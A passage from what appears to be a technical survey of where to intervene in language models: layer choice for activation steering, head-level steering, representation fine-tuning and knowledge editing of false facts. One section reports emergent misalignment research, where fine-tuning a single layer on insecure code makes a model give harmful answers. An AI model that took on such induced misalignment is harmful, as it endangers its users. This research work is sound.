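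In both models, the best band had the middle of the three widths tested, which is decent evidence against simply making a band wider. But the widest bands covered only a quarter of Qwen's layers and 30% of Llama's, so the sweep didn't test an edit to every layer. Both of the best bands start about 70% of the way through the model. This might help someone choose a band in a third model, though two models are weak evidence for a general rule.

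### Skipping layers where the classes lie on the same side

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, argue that much of the damage from steering comes from layers where the concept isn't properly represented. They apply Angular Steering, an earlier method that rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector, only to layers that pass a test.

The test uses one direction $\hat d$ for the whole model, namely the difference of means from whichever layer agrees best with those from the other layers. At each layer $l$, they project the two class means onto this direction, and they steer the layer only if the projections have opposite signs:

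$$(\mu_{+}^{(l)}\cdot \hat d)\,(\mu_{-}^{(l)}\cdot \hat d) < 0$$

A layer with projections of 3 and −2 passes the test, but one with projections of 6 and 1 fails, although the classes are equally far apart. Adding a constant to every activation could therefore change the outcome without changing how well the layer separates the classes. The position of zero still matters for a rotation, because a half turn takes 3 to −3, which is close to the other class at −2, but takes 6 to −6, which is far from the other class at 1. The test would make less sense for a method that adds vectors.

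In Qwen2.5-7B, both classes project near zero in the early layers, take opposite signs in the middle layers, and move closer together again towards the end. The test still measures only activations, and Okamoto and Sarti's results show that these can be a poor guide to where an edit has an effect. *TopoSteer* similarly criticises earlier ways of selecting layers for scoring how separable a behaviour is without steering the model to check. It warns that steering a badly chosen layer can be worse than not steering at all.

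The coherence results are nevertheless good. Dang and Ngo steered eight models around the full circle in steps of 10 degrees. Perplexity never rose above their limit of 2.0 with their method, but it often did with two versions of Angular Steering, especially in the smaller models.

It is hard to say how much of this comes from skipping layers, because Dang and Ngo also changed the formula for the rotation. The older formula, as they print it, preserves the length of activations, though they argue that it doesn't. The length stays the same by Pythagoras, because the formula replaces only the part of the activation that lies in the plane, and the replacement is a vector of the same length in the same plane.

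The new formula also preserves differences between inputs within the plane that the older one removes. If the part of an activation in the plane is $(3, 4)$, the older formula at 0 degrees moves it to $(5, 0)$, and it would move every other activation onto that same axis. The new formula leaves $(3, 4)$ unchanged at 0 degrees and moves it to $(-4, 3)$ at 90 degrees. Preserving these differences could by itself explain some of the improvement in coherence. The cleanest test would compare the new rotation applied at every layer with the same rotation applied only at the selected layers. That test would still need to account for the total rotation, because if the edits act on the residual stream itself, turning it by 90 degrees at two layers in a row turns it by 180.

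### Three attention heads

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, narrowed the target much further. They suspected that steering makes text incoherent because the residual stream mixes everything the model has computed so far, so a vector taken from it includes unrelated information. They therefore looked for the parts of the model that first write a persona into the stream.

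Researchers computed a difference of means for each of six personas, including a humorous and a sycophantic one, at the input and output of every attention and feed-forward part. In the residual stream, the persona's direction changed gradually at first, turned sharply after one attention part (in layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B), and then hardly changed up to the last layer. To find the heads responsible, they took the dot product of each head's contribution with the attention part's total persona vector. In each model, the same three heads scored highest for all six personas.

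Interventions also supported these geometric findings. Steering the output of individual attention and feed-forward parts had a large effect only at the attention parts already identified (layer 19 for hallucination in Qwen). When a prompt asked for a persona, switching off the high-scoring heads in a few layers made the persona much weaker, while switching off random heads did not.

To compare places to steer, they varied the strength at each place and had another model grade the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The score for a place is the average of the highest trait scores it can reach while coherence stays at 80 or above. This compares each place at its best strengths, which avoids the problem of matching doses. Here are two of the 24 comparisons, one typical and one where the heads did worse:

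| Where the vector goes | Humour, Qwen | Hallucination, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Stream after the feed-forward part | 17.8 | 26.4 |
| Stream after the attention part | 29.6 | 56.3 |
| Output of the whole attention part | 28.9 | 36.3 |
| Three heads | 60.7 | 38.5 |

Steering the three heads worked best in 20 of the 24 comparisons, which covered both strengthening and suppressing each persona. The exceptions in Llama were all attempts to strengthen a harmful trait, where steering the residual stream right after attention worked better. Izawa and colleagues take this to mean that harmful responses involve more than style.

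These results show that steering the whole stream has drawbacks, even at one layer. They don't measure how steering more layers would change those drawbacks. A precise target can also span several layers. The researchers found such heads in several attention layers of two larger models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They suggest that larger models may spread the function more widely, but the two models also have different architectures, so size may not be the reason.

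In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, scores on the knowledge test MMLU moved by less than half a point for every persona except hallucination, even at steering strengths that made the text incoherent. IFEval scores also changed too late to reveal this. Lu and colleagues used IFEval and a harder version of MMLU as two of their four tests of activation capping, so good scores on them don't prove that capped models still write well. Capping may disturb the text less than strong steering does, since it leaves many activations unchanged, but this would have to be measured separately.

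### One choice for all inputs?

All these methods choose their target once and use it for every input. There were reasons to doubt this approach before the methods appeared. In 2024, Daniel Tan and colleagues found that a steering vector's effect varies greatly between inputs, and that for some inputs it is the opposite of the one intended. The best single layer also varies between inputs. Gadgil and colleagues chose only one layer for each input, partly because choosing several would also require deciding how many.

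In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) steered Llama-3-8B and Aya-Expanse-8B, which have 32 layers each, on yes/no questions about six traits such as conscientiousness. For each question, they tried all 4,960 possible sets of three layers and recorded how much each set raised the probability of the answer that matches the trait. This search finds the set with the largest gain, but it requires knowing that answer in advance, so they trained a small network to rank the layers from the question's text alone.

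The network's three layers achieved an average of 93% of the best possible gain on Llama and 65% on Aya across the six traits, counting only questions where the unsteered model gave the matching answer a probability below 99%. Aya had little room for improvement, since this limit excluded 80% of its questions, compared with 42% of Llama's. For one trait, only 8 of Aya's 100 test questions remained. The worst result was for Aya's interest in cognitive enhancement, where the network gained 2.5 of a possible 10.9 percentage points. The method and data were the same for both models, so a technique can work very well on one model of this size and much less well on another.

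Trying every set of three layers was mostly unnecessary. On Llama, taking the three layers with the largest individual effects recovered at least 93% of the best gain for every trait, and on Aya between 68% and 98%. Steering two layers together gave a result that differed from the sum of their separate effects by only a few thousandths in probability. This is close to what the first-order model of spreading predicts, and it suggests that the effect of steering one layer seldom depends on whether another is steered too.

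More layers weren't always better either. In a third of the best three-layer sets for Llama and 61% of those for Aya, one layer was near the input and had almost no effect. The search had to return three layers even when two were enough, as they were for those questions. When the third layer had an effect of its own, it added 7 to 8 points.

Layers may not need to be chosen separately for every question, at least on Llama. In another experiment, they steered each question at the best layers of a different question. On questions about Llama's desire to maximize its impact on the world, steering at a question's own best layers gained 33.0 points. Layers borrowed from a question with the same correct answer, yes or no, gained 30.0, but layers from a question with the opposite answer gained only 13.0.

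Most of the benefit on this trait therefore comes from knowing whether the answer should be yes or no. Nelwan and Wicaksono suggest that the steering vectors contain some preference for the word "yes" or "no" as well as the trait, and that choosing layers by question can compensate for it. The benefit might be smaller in free text, which has no such pair of words. On Aya, using layers borrowed from other questions with the same answer lost more, between 4.4 and 9.8 points, so more of the variation there seems to depend on the individual question.

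### When the selection itself is unstable

Choosing layers well also requires a selection method that stays reliable when the prompts change. Le and Le (2026) tested one such method, LayerNavigator, in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*. LayerNavigator scores a layer by how well it separates the two classes and how consistently individual pairs of examples align with the steering vector. Le and Le swapped in synonyms or changed characters in the prompts used to build the vectors, roughly preserving the meaning, and ran the selection again.

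The abstract reports that the layer LayerNavigator selects moved by up to 17 positions, but the detailed results include two shifts of 20. The selected layer isn't necessarily the one where steering works best, so Le and Le also steered each layer in turn to find the best one. Their main results cover 36 combinations of three models, four ways of making the vector and three personas. With the original prompts, the selected layer was within three positions of the best one in 27 combinations. With the altered prompts, the average distance was three positions or less in only 7.

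A band of adjacent layers can compensate for the first kind of error. Seven layers centred on LayerNavigator's choice would have included the best layer in those 27 combinations. With altered prompts, average distances of 10 to 20 layers were common, and a band wide enough to cover them would include most of the model's layers.

But that is a worst case, because Le and Le's software searched for changes that would make steering fail. Ordinary typing errors would probably move the selection less. The number of layers it moves is also a poor measure of how much effect is lost. If ten neighbouring layers work almost equally well, the best one can change with every new set of prompts without noticeably changing the output.

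### Three layers against all 32

Steering every layer seems appealing if the right layers differ between inputs and the methods for finding them are fragile. Nelwan and Wicaksono's experiments allow a direct comparison with the sets of three layers, which they steered at full strength. They also steered all 32 layers, once with each layer's vector at full strength and once at about 18% of it ($1/\sqrt{32}$). The table shows the change in the probability of the matching answer, in percentage points, averaged over the six traits. It includes the questions that left no room for improvement, so the gains are smaller than those above.

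| Layers steered | Llama-3-8B | Aya-Expanse-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three, chosen for each question by the network | +16.7 | +3.2 |
| Three fixed layers, chosen by LayerNavigator | +8.9 | about 0 |
| Three fixed layers with the largest average effect | +4.4 | +2.4 |
| All 32 at full strength | −26.2 | −0.4 |
| All 32 at 18% strength | +9.2 | −0.1 |

Intervening at full strength at every layer failed badly on Llama. For five of the six traits, the probability of the matching answer ended up at about 50%. That is roughly what a model would score if it ignored the question, because "yes" matches the trait in some questions and "no" matches it in others. For three traits, the text Llama wrote to explain its answers also broke down.

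The weaker version, which used 18% strength at all 32 layers, did about as well as LayerNavigator's fixed choice and better than the fixed layers with the largest average effect, without any selection. But it gained only a little over half as much as choosing layers for each question. A smaller total dose doesn't explain the difference, since the weaker version added up to 5.7 full-strength vectors, against three for the chosen layers, if we ignore differences in the vectors' lengths. The researchers tried only two strengths across all layers, so another might have done better.

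Spreading over every layer to avoid missing the right one can also weaken the effect, because for some inputs the vector at a given layer has the opposite of the intended effect. Suppose an input has a sensitivity of 0.6 at one layer and −0.4 at another. Four units at the first layer have an effect of 2.4, while two units at each layer have a combined effect of only 0.4.

Steering the three fixed layers with the largest average effect corrected 223 wrong answers and spoiled 96 right ones, counted over both models and both strength settings. Steering five layers instead of three corrected only 5 more wrong answers (228) but spoiled 153 more right ones (249). The total dose also rose, so the extra layers may not be the only cause of the additional errors.

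A band avoids some of this because neighbouring layers tend to be similar. Steering vectors from different middle layers had an average cosine similarity of 0.65 in Llama and 0.61 in Aya, and Nelwan and Wicaksono describe these layers as near-substitutes. Including a neighbour of a good layer is therefore less risky than including a distant one. This may be part of why a band worked for Lu and colleagues, although they capped activations instead of adding vectors.

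Variation between inputs counts against any fixed choice of layers, including steering all of them, so it is a weaker argument for spreading than it first seems. Where researchers can measure each layer's effect on prompts like those the model will be given, choosing a few layers looks better. Where they can't, steering every layer weakly is a reasonable fallback on a model like Llama, but it had no effect on Aya, which only a test on Aya would have revealed.

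## What does low-rank representation fine-tuning gain from acting at many layers?

Low-rank representation fine-tuning trains its edits at all the chosen layers together, until the edited model gives the answers in a training set. The best-known version is LoReFT, which Wu and colleagues introduced in *ReFT* (2024). By contrast, when Nelwan and Wicaksono steered all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B at full strength, they added vectors that nobody had fitted to work together.

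### From swapping a subspace to training an edit

LoReFT grew out of a form of activation patching that copies only part of an activation from one input, the source, to another, the base. When the part is a subspace of $r$ dimensions, the swap turns the base activation $h$ into

$$h' = h + R^{\top}(Rs - Rh)$$

where $s$ is the source activation. The matrix $R$ has $r$ rows, which are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and $d$ columns, one for each number in the activation. $Rh$ lists the components of $h$ along the $r$ directions, and $Rs$ does the same for $s$. The bracket holds the differences between them, and $R^{\top}$ turns these back into a vector of length $d$. With $R = (1, 0, 0)$, $h = (2, 1, 4)$ and $s = (5, 7, 0)$, the difference is 3 and the result is $(5, 1, 4)$.

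LoReFT does without the second input and learns what to put in the subspace instead:

$$h' = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

$W$ has the same shape as $R$, and $b$ is a list of $r$ numbers. Together they define a target, $Wh + b$, that depends on the activation $h$. Suppose training produces $W = (0, 1, 0)$ and $b = 4$. The target for $h = (2, 1, 4)$ is then $1 + 4 = 5$, and the result is again $(5, 1, 4)$. The activation $(2, 3, 4)$ has a target of $3 + 4 = 7$ and becomes $(7, 3, 4)$.

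Some of the earlier edits are special cases of this formula. If $W$ and $b$ are zero, it removes the component of $h$ in the subspace, which for $r = 1$ is directional ablation. If $W = R$, it becomes $h + R^{\top}b$, which adds a fixed vector, as in steering. Training can produce either kind of edit, or something in between, at each layer.

Letting the target depend on the input seems to improve accuracy. Wu and colleagues compared versions of the formula at every layer of LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, averaging accuracy over four arithmetic tests. Adding a fixed vector gave 31.3% on the 7B model and 39.5% on the 13B model. Setting the subspace to a fixed target gave 37.1% and 47.4%, and full LoReFT, where the target depends on the input, gave 42.6% and 49.6%. The two simpler versions had half as many trainable parameters and used settings tuned for LoReFT, so the comparison somewhat favours LoReFT.

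### What there is to choose

$R$ and $W$ contain $rd$ numbers each and $b$ contains $r$, so each layer has $2rd + r$ parameters. With $d = 4096$ and $r = 4$, that makes 32,772 per layer, or about 1.05 million for one edit at each of 32 layers. This is few even compared with LoRA, the most common way to fine-tune weights with few trainable parameters, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix it changes. On eight commonsense tests with LLaMA-7B, LoReFT averaged 80.2% with trainable parameters equal to 0.03% of the model's total, while LoRA averaged 74.7% with 0.83%. LoRA did better on the arithmetic tests, scoring 46.9% to LoReFT's 42.6%.

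Wu and colleagues tune the choice of layers, as they do the rank $r$ and the learning rate. They also tune which prompt tokens to edit, taking some from the start of the prompt and some from the end. They don't edit the generated tokens, so an edit affects those tokens mainly when attention in a later layer reads from an edited prompt token. This limits the effect of edits at late layers. An edit after the last layer can directly change only the first generated token, because no attention remains to read the edit.

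*From Weights to Activations* (2026), a review of steering as a way to adapt models, notes that choosing layers and positions for these methods takes expertise. *ReFT* recommends starting with all layers, then using fewer if the edit has too many parameters.

### All layers or a few?

The advice is based on a rather narrow search. The table shows which sets of layers were tried and which did best. DiReFT is a simpler variant that drops the subtraction of $Rh$ and the requirement that the rows of $R$ be orthogonal. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tests.

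| Task and model | Sets tried | Best set |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K mathematics, LLaMA-7B | three sets of 8 layers, all 32 | all for LoReFT, 8 layers for DiReFT |
| Instruction following, LLaMA-7B | 2, 3 or 4 layers | 4 layers (3, 9, 18 and 24) |
| GLUE, RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large | layers 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11; all | all, on all eight tests |

*ReFT* reports which settings won these searches but not by how much. On GSM8K, the researchers compared settings on 300 problems. At an accuracy of about 25%, chance alone would move such a score by two or three points, so a narrow win for all layers would mean little. On the 24-layer RoBERTa-large, the smaller set of layers lies entirely in the lower half of the model. Using all layers may have won there because it included the upper half rather than because it used more layers.

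DiReFT's best setting for mathematics used 8 layers at a higher rank and trained as many parameters in total as LoReFT did over 32 layers. DiReFT scored 79.0% on common sense and 40.6% on arithmetic, slightly lower than LoReFT on both, but the two methods differ in more than the layers they act on.

For instruction following, the researchers didn't try acting at all layers at once, but LoReFT did better with four layers than LoRA or fine-tuning all the weights. They trained Llama-2 7B on a set of good answers and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of an older OpenAI model. GPT-4 preferred the answers from LoReFT in 85.6% of cases, compared with 81.5% for LoRA and 80.9% for full fine-tuning. These searches don't show that most layers contribute, though all layers are a convenient place to start.

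### Edits that adapt to one another

A better argument for acting at many layers is that LoReFT trains all its edits together. Steering vectors computed separately can overshoot when combined, and fitting edits in order lets later ones compensate for earlier ones but not the reverse. In LoReFT, the optimiser measures the error at the model's output with every edit switched on, then adjusts all of them. If the edit at layer 5 already removes most of the error, the edit at layer 20 tends to stay small. If the edit at layer 20 partly cancels what the one at layer 5 adds, training can adjust both.

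The same process can spread an edit over layers where it isn't needed. The earlier four-layer model has sensitivities of 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0. If we train one dose per layer until the total effect is 2.4, a dose of 4 at layer 2 would be enough, but many other combinations would fit the training data equally well. Plain gradient descent from zero moves each dose in proportion to its layer's sensitivity, so the doses end at about 0.5, 3.1, 1.6 and 0.

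Adam, the kind of optimiser that Wu and colleagues used, rescales its steps so that parameters with small gradients move about as fast as those with large ones. In this example it would end at 2.4 for each of the first three layers, even though one is six times as sensitive as another. The size of a trained edit at a layer can therefore depend more on the optimiser than on the layer.

Edits trained together may also stop working when separated. *From Weights to Activations* notes little systematic evaluation of combining edits from separate training runs. *ReFT* gives a few encouraging examples. The researchers trained one half of a subspace to complete sentences in German and the other half to follow instructions. With both halves active, the model answered English questions in German. They didn't measure how often this works.

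### Does it help to choose the place first?

If training can adapt an edit to its location, choosing that location carefully should matter less than it does for untrained steering. *LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) is a good test of this. The method first learns a scaling factor for every number in every attention head's output, with a penalty that keeps most factors small. It then selects the 3% of heads with the largest factors (32 heads in Llama 2-7B), discards the factors, and trains a vector to add to each selected head's output.

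To check whether the choice of heads matters, they trained vectors for the same number of heads chosen in three other ways: at random, by the accuracy of a linear probe on each head, and by taking whole layers with the highest probe accuracy, which puts the heads in one or two layers. The table gives accuracy averaged over Gemma-7B, Llama 2-7B and Llama 2-13B. MQuAKE's questions are about what would follow if some fact were different, and CLUTRR's are about family relationships.

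| Heads trained | TruthfulQA | MQuAKE | CLUTRR | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7 | 22.5 | 63.2 | 38.5 |
| Whole layers, by probe | 43.6 | 72.7 | 85.2 | 67.2 |
| Random | 52.0 | 68.1 | 88.2 | 69.4 |
| Single heads, by probe | 56.8 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| LoFiT's selection | 58.4 | 73.0 | 88.7 | 73.4 |

Training at selected heads scores 4 points higher on average than training at random heads, and Yin and colleagues report that heads selected for one task work less well on another. But training at random heads already gives nearly nine tenths of the improvement over the untrained model, and on CLUTRR the selection makes almost no difference. Training matters far more than the choice of heads here. On MQuAKE, adding untrained difference vectors to probe-selected heads brought Llama 2-7B to 34.5%, while trained vectors at heads chosen by the same rule brought it to 73.8%.

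Almost all of the random heads' lead over whole layers comes from one result, Llama 2-13B on TruthfulQA, where whole layers scored 31.5% and random heads 54.3%. Without it, whole layers average 71.6% and random heads 71.3%. So although the random heads are scattered over the model's depth, their lead is weak evidence for spreading interventions across layers. Spreading the heads evenly, with the same number from each layer, also worked worse than drawing them without regard to layer.

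### How far one layer can go

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, train a single steering vector at one layer and, like LoReFT, apply it only to a few tokens of the prompt. They learn the vector's direction and strength together, so they don't need to search for a strength afterwards. They test the method on AxBench, where a model has to work a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge into its answers. A combined score from 0 to 2 reflects whether the concept is present, how relevant the answer is to the question and how fluent it is.

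| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.322 |
| LoReFT, rank 4 | 0.701 | 0.777 |
| One trained vector, prompt only | 0.803 | 0.905 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 |

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of layers, because the new vectors also had a different training objective and the LoReFT scores come from an earlier paper. Still, a single vector at one layer can beat a more flexible edit if the vector is trained well enough.

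"Without sacrifice" is too strong, because accuracy on a short version of GSM8K fell from 79% to 50% on the 2B model, from 93% to 67% on the 9B model and from 97% to 79% on Qwen2.5-32B. Vectors trained for the same layer but applied to every token, including the generated ones, left accuracy below 7% on all three. Restricting the tokens preserved far more accuracy, although both kinds of vector acted at only one layer. Bao and colleagues also found that the best direction for editing a few prompt tokens differs from the best one for editing all tokens, so a trained direction depends partly on where it is applied.

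The choice of layer still matters when only one layer is edited. *Towards Context-Robust LLMs* (2025) trains an edit that helps a model cope with misleading or useless documents in its prompt, and edits before about layer 15 worked better than later ones. The paper tentatively suggests that the model retrieves its own knowledge in the middle layers, so the edit has to come before them. Early edits may instead work better because more layers come after them and can react. Comparing trained edits across layers can't separate these explanations, because it measures how well the rest of the network can use an edit at each depth.

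### Fine-tuning the weights of one layer

The clearest case of a single layer having a large effect comes from fine-tuning weights. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which is known as emergent misalignment. Other researchers repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which has 64 layers, but applied LoRA to only one layer at a time. Training layer 21 or 41 alone produced strong misalignment, while layer 31 produced a moderate amount and layer 51 almost none.

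They then tried to reduce each fine-tuned layer to a steering vector. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on an unrelated task, recorded how the activations differed after the trained layer, and averaged the differences that pointed in similar directions. Adding this average to the original model produced misaligned answers, but only after they multiplied it by 150 at layer 21, 35 at layer 31 and 20 at layer 41. When the steered model was as misaligned as the fine-tuned one, its text was less coherent.

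The imperfect match is weak evidence for the researchers' suggestion that emergent misalignment may be spread over several layers, since LoRA at one layer had been enough. The fixed vector that fell short changes every activation in the same way, whereas the effect of a weight change depends on the input. The arithmetic results in *ReFT* show a similar gap between fixed vectors and edits that depend on the input. Training could produce misalignment from either layer 21 or layer 41, but that doesn't mean misalignment resides in both.

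### Where fine-tuning changes a model

Training all the layers usually changes the activations most near the output. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) measured this in 240 training runs on 15 models with 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It compared activations at seven depths before and after training and fitted a line to the amount of change by depth. The line rose towards the output in 189 of 190 ordinary runs, including runs with LoRA at every layer. The concentration of the change depended mostly on the model, with the final layer accounting for 41% of the change in BERT-base and 98% in GPT-2.

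Later layers might change more because they receive larger updates. To test this, Billa rescaled the updates after each training step so that every layer's weights changed by the same fraction of their size. In models where the feed-forward part reads the attention part's output, as in the transformers described so far, the line still rose in 10 of 12 cases. In models where the two parts read the same input in parallel, it rose in only 3 of 8 cases, and barely in one of those. For Pythia-160m, trained on ordinary next-token prediction, equal updates reduced the slope from 0.131 to zero. But the slope with equal updates was 0.265 in the larger Pythia-1.4B, so the difference between the two designs may not hold for larger models.

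Billa interprets a slope across depth that remains when all layers receive equal updates as a sign of real structure in the model. The residual stream may explain at least part of this slope more simply. It carries early changes forward, so activations near the output reflect how training changed all the layers before them. The measured change could then grow with depth even if every layer had changed equally. The profile shows where activations differ after training, which need not be where training made the changes that caused the difference.

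### A new route or an old one?

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that LoReFT may work by creating new causal pathways or by changing the strength of existing ones, and they leave the question to later research. In a relevant experiment, they trained a fixed edit with a single direction (4,097 parameters) at one layer, applied only to the last token of a short prompt. At most layers, this edit made LLaMA-7B recite the first 2,048 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* without an error. The model had probably seen the book in training, since the same kind of edit could reproduce only about 128 random tokens. The edit may therefore have triggered an existing memory, but its success at most layers doesn't show where that memory is.

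In the other experiment, a single edit of this kind learned to map as many as 256 arbitrary labels to random tokens, with nearly perfect recall at layer 20 of LLaMA-13B. The researchers made up these pairings, so the model can't have contained them already, and training must have produced them using the layers after the edit. Training could also create a new way to do a task that the model already performs by other means, and the edit's accuracy on that task would not reveal the difference.

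## Do changes to the weights hold better when spread over several layers?

A change to the weights stays in the model, unlike an edit to activations, which lasts only while someone applies it. The change has to survive whatever comes later, such as thousands of further changes or an attempt to undo it. Researchers have studied this most closely in knowledge editing, which changes a fact that a model has memorized. An edit might, for example, make a model complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "baseball". A good edit also works when someone rephrases the prompt, and it leaves the model's answers about other athletes unchanged.

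### One layer or several

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME, which writes a fact into one feed-forward part in the middle of the model. ROME treats the last matrix $W$ of that part as a memory. The matrix receives a vector $k$, the key, that stands for the subject, and returns what the model recalls about it. ROME finds an output $v$ that makes the model give the new answer, then changes the matrix so that $k$ produces $v$:

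$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}$$

Multiplying both sides by $k$ confirms that $W'k = v$. The matrix $C$ describes the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it keeps the outputs for those keys as close as possible to what they were. The researchers chose the layer by causal tracing, in which they corrupted the input and looked for activations that restored the right answer. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well, so editing one should be enough. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) questions whether causal tracing finds the best layer to edit.

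MEMIT, introduced by Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), edits several layers instead of one, such as layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J. The researchers had found that feed-forward parts across a range of layers recall facts together, and earlier work suggested that smaller changes to weights are more robust. In October 2026, *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* still used MEMIT as the representative method of its kind.

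MEMIT first finds a target $z$ for the residual stream after the last edited layer $L$, at the last token of the subject. It then works through the layers in order and gives layer $l$ an equal share of what is still missing:

$$r^{(l)} = \frac{z - h^{(L)}}{L - l + 1}$$

Here $h^{(L)}$ is the stream after layer $L$ with all the edits so far in place. Suppose we edit layers 4 to 8 and the stream after layer 8 has to move by 10 units. Layer 4's share is $10/5 = 2$, which leaves 8. Layer 5's share is $8/4 = 2$, and layers 6 to 8 follow the same pattern.

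A layer may make less than its share of the change, because MEMIT inserts many facts at once and only approximates each target. MEMIT measures the remaining change again after every layer, so any shortfall is passed on to later layers. The table shows how much of the change each layer makes.

| Layer | Every write is exact | Only layer 4 writes half its share | Every layer writes half its share |
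|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.25 | 1.13 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.25 | 1.31 |
| 7 | 2 | 2.25 | 1.64 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.46 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 7.54 |

A single layer that wrote half of what was needed would reach only 5, so several attempts help. But no later layer can correct the last one's error, and its share in the final column has grown to 4.92. The example also assumes that later layers pass on earlier writes unchanged. If layer 4's write causes layer 5 to add something at right angles to it, layers 6 to 8 have to cancel that too. A correction fitted to one set of prompts may not work for others.

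### How much does the spreading contribute?

After MEMIT inserted 10,000 false facts into GPT-J, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 50.2% for ROME. But ROME inserted the facts one after another and MEMIT inserted them all together, so this comparison doesn't show that spreading the changes over layers helps. A better test in the MEMIT paper ran the method on different sets of layers. Using more layers made the edits more successful and more specific, while editing late layers worked much worse.

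One layer has room for 10,000 facts, though it is difficult to add them without harming the model in other ways. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer succeeded in 99.4% of cases, but the model's text became highly repetitive, and the share of neighbouring facts it got right fell from 83.5% to 46.9%.

Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, separated MEMIT's objective from the step that spreads an edit over several layers. They showed that ROME and MEMIT have the same objective, which is to keep the outputs for old keys and produce new outputs for new keys. ROME requires the new outputs to be exact, while MEMIT uses a least-squares fit. Either can edit one layer or several. With one layer and one fact at a time, their combined scores for success, rephrasing and specificity were almost the same. Both scored 92.34 on GPT-J, and on GPT-2 XL ROME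 scored 89.57 and MEMIT scored 89.51.

Editing a single layer with MEMIT was enough for batches of up to 256 facts in Llama-2 7B, 1,024 in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in GPT-J. For larger batches, spreading the edits over several layers improved the results on the two GPT models but not on Llama. Gupta and colleagues also derived a version of ROME that inserts up to 10,000 facts at once and performs much like MEMIT, so ROME's poor result with 10,000 facts probably came largely from inserting them one at a time.

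Spreading edits over several layers also did not protect models from the damage caused by long sequences of edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) found that models edited with ROME, which changes a single layer, slowly forgot earlier edits until one further edit disabled the model, sometimes after about 100 edits and sometimes after about 1,000. MEMIT, which spreads each edit over several layers, led to the same gradual forgetting followed by sudden failure.

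### Are equal shares the right ones?

MEMIT computes the change for the last layer it edits and distributes shares of it to the others, a step known as residual distribution. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, argue that this makes edits less accurate. They simulated edits by adding a layer's share to its feed-forward output, one layer at a time, and measured how much the probability of the new answer rose. In three models, the rise was close to 1 at the last layer, below 0.7 at all the others and below 0.1 at the first. When they computed the change for each layer directly, the rise was close to 1 at every layer.

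This is less damaging than it looks, because the first of five layers gets only a fifth of the change, and MEMIT never relies on that fifth alone. A fairer test would compare changes of the same size. There is stronger evidence in the outputs MEMIT aims for at each layer, which differ more from the directly computed ones the further the layer is from the last edited layer. Later layers transform what they receive, so a vector that works after layer 8 may not be the right one to write at layer 4.

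Li and colleagues also derive a limit on the resulting error in the weights. Let $R_l^{*}$ be the exact change needed at layer $l$, $R_L$ the change computed for the last layer, and $R_l = R_L/(L-l+1)$ the share. For a model edited in successive batches:

$$\lVert \Delta_l^{*} - \Delta_l\rVert \le \left(\lVert R_l^{*} - R_L\rVert + (L-l)\lVert R_l\rVert\right)\lVert Q\rVert$$

The left side is the error, and $Q$ depends on the keys of the old and new facts. The researchers measured the first term in the bracket and found that it grew with distance. The second term is zero at the last layer and, going back one layer at a time, $\frac12$, $\frac23$, $\frac34$ and $\frac45$ of the length of $R_L$, so it soon levels off.

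As the paper acknowledges, a rising upper limit doesn't prove that the error itself rises. Its argument that the limit also rises with the number of past edits seems doubtful, because the keys from those edits enter $Q$ through an inverse, so more of them should tend to make $Q$ smaller. But the measured errors it reports do grow with both the batch size and the number of edits.

Their alternative, BLUE, edits only the first and last of the chosen layers and computes each change directly. They settled on two layers after computing changes for all the layers in turn and finding that little further change was needed after the second. On Llama-3 8B, optimisation took an average of 25 steps at the first layer, 11 at the second, 0.6 at the third and none after that. The table shows the effect of adding BLUE to MEMIT for 2,000 false facts in batches of 100.

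| Model | New answer preferred (%) | Same, rephrased (%) | Neighbouring facts kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 65.7 → 99.6 | 64.7 → 94.1 | 51.6 → 83.8 |
| GPT-J | 98.6 → 99.7 | 95.5 → 96.9 | 63.6 → 74.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 94.7 → 98.3 | 85.8 → 88.7 | 60.5 → 67.1 |

BLUE improved 86 of 96 results across four editing methods, three models and two datasets, with an average gain of 35.59%. That average is probably high largely because some methods had nearly collapsed without BLUE, including one whose success rate rose from 0.15% to 60.5%. The figures without BLUE come from an earlier paper, so small differences mean little. The large differences show that well-fitted edits to two layers can work better than an edit split equally over five or six. They don't show that editing fewer layers is better in general, because BLUE changes both the number of layers and the way each edit is computed.

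### Five layers that act together

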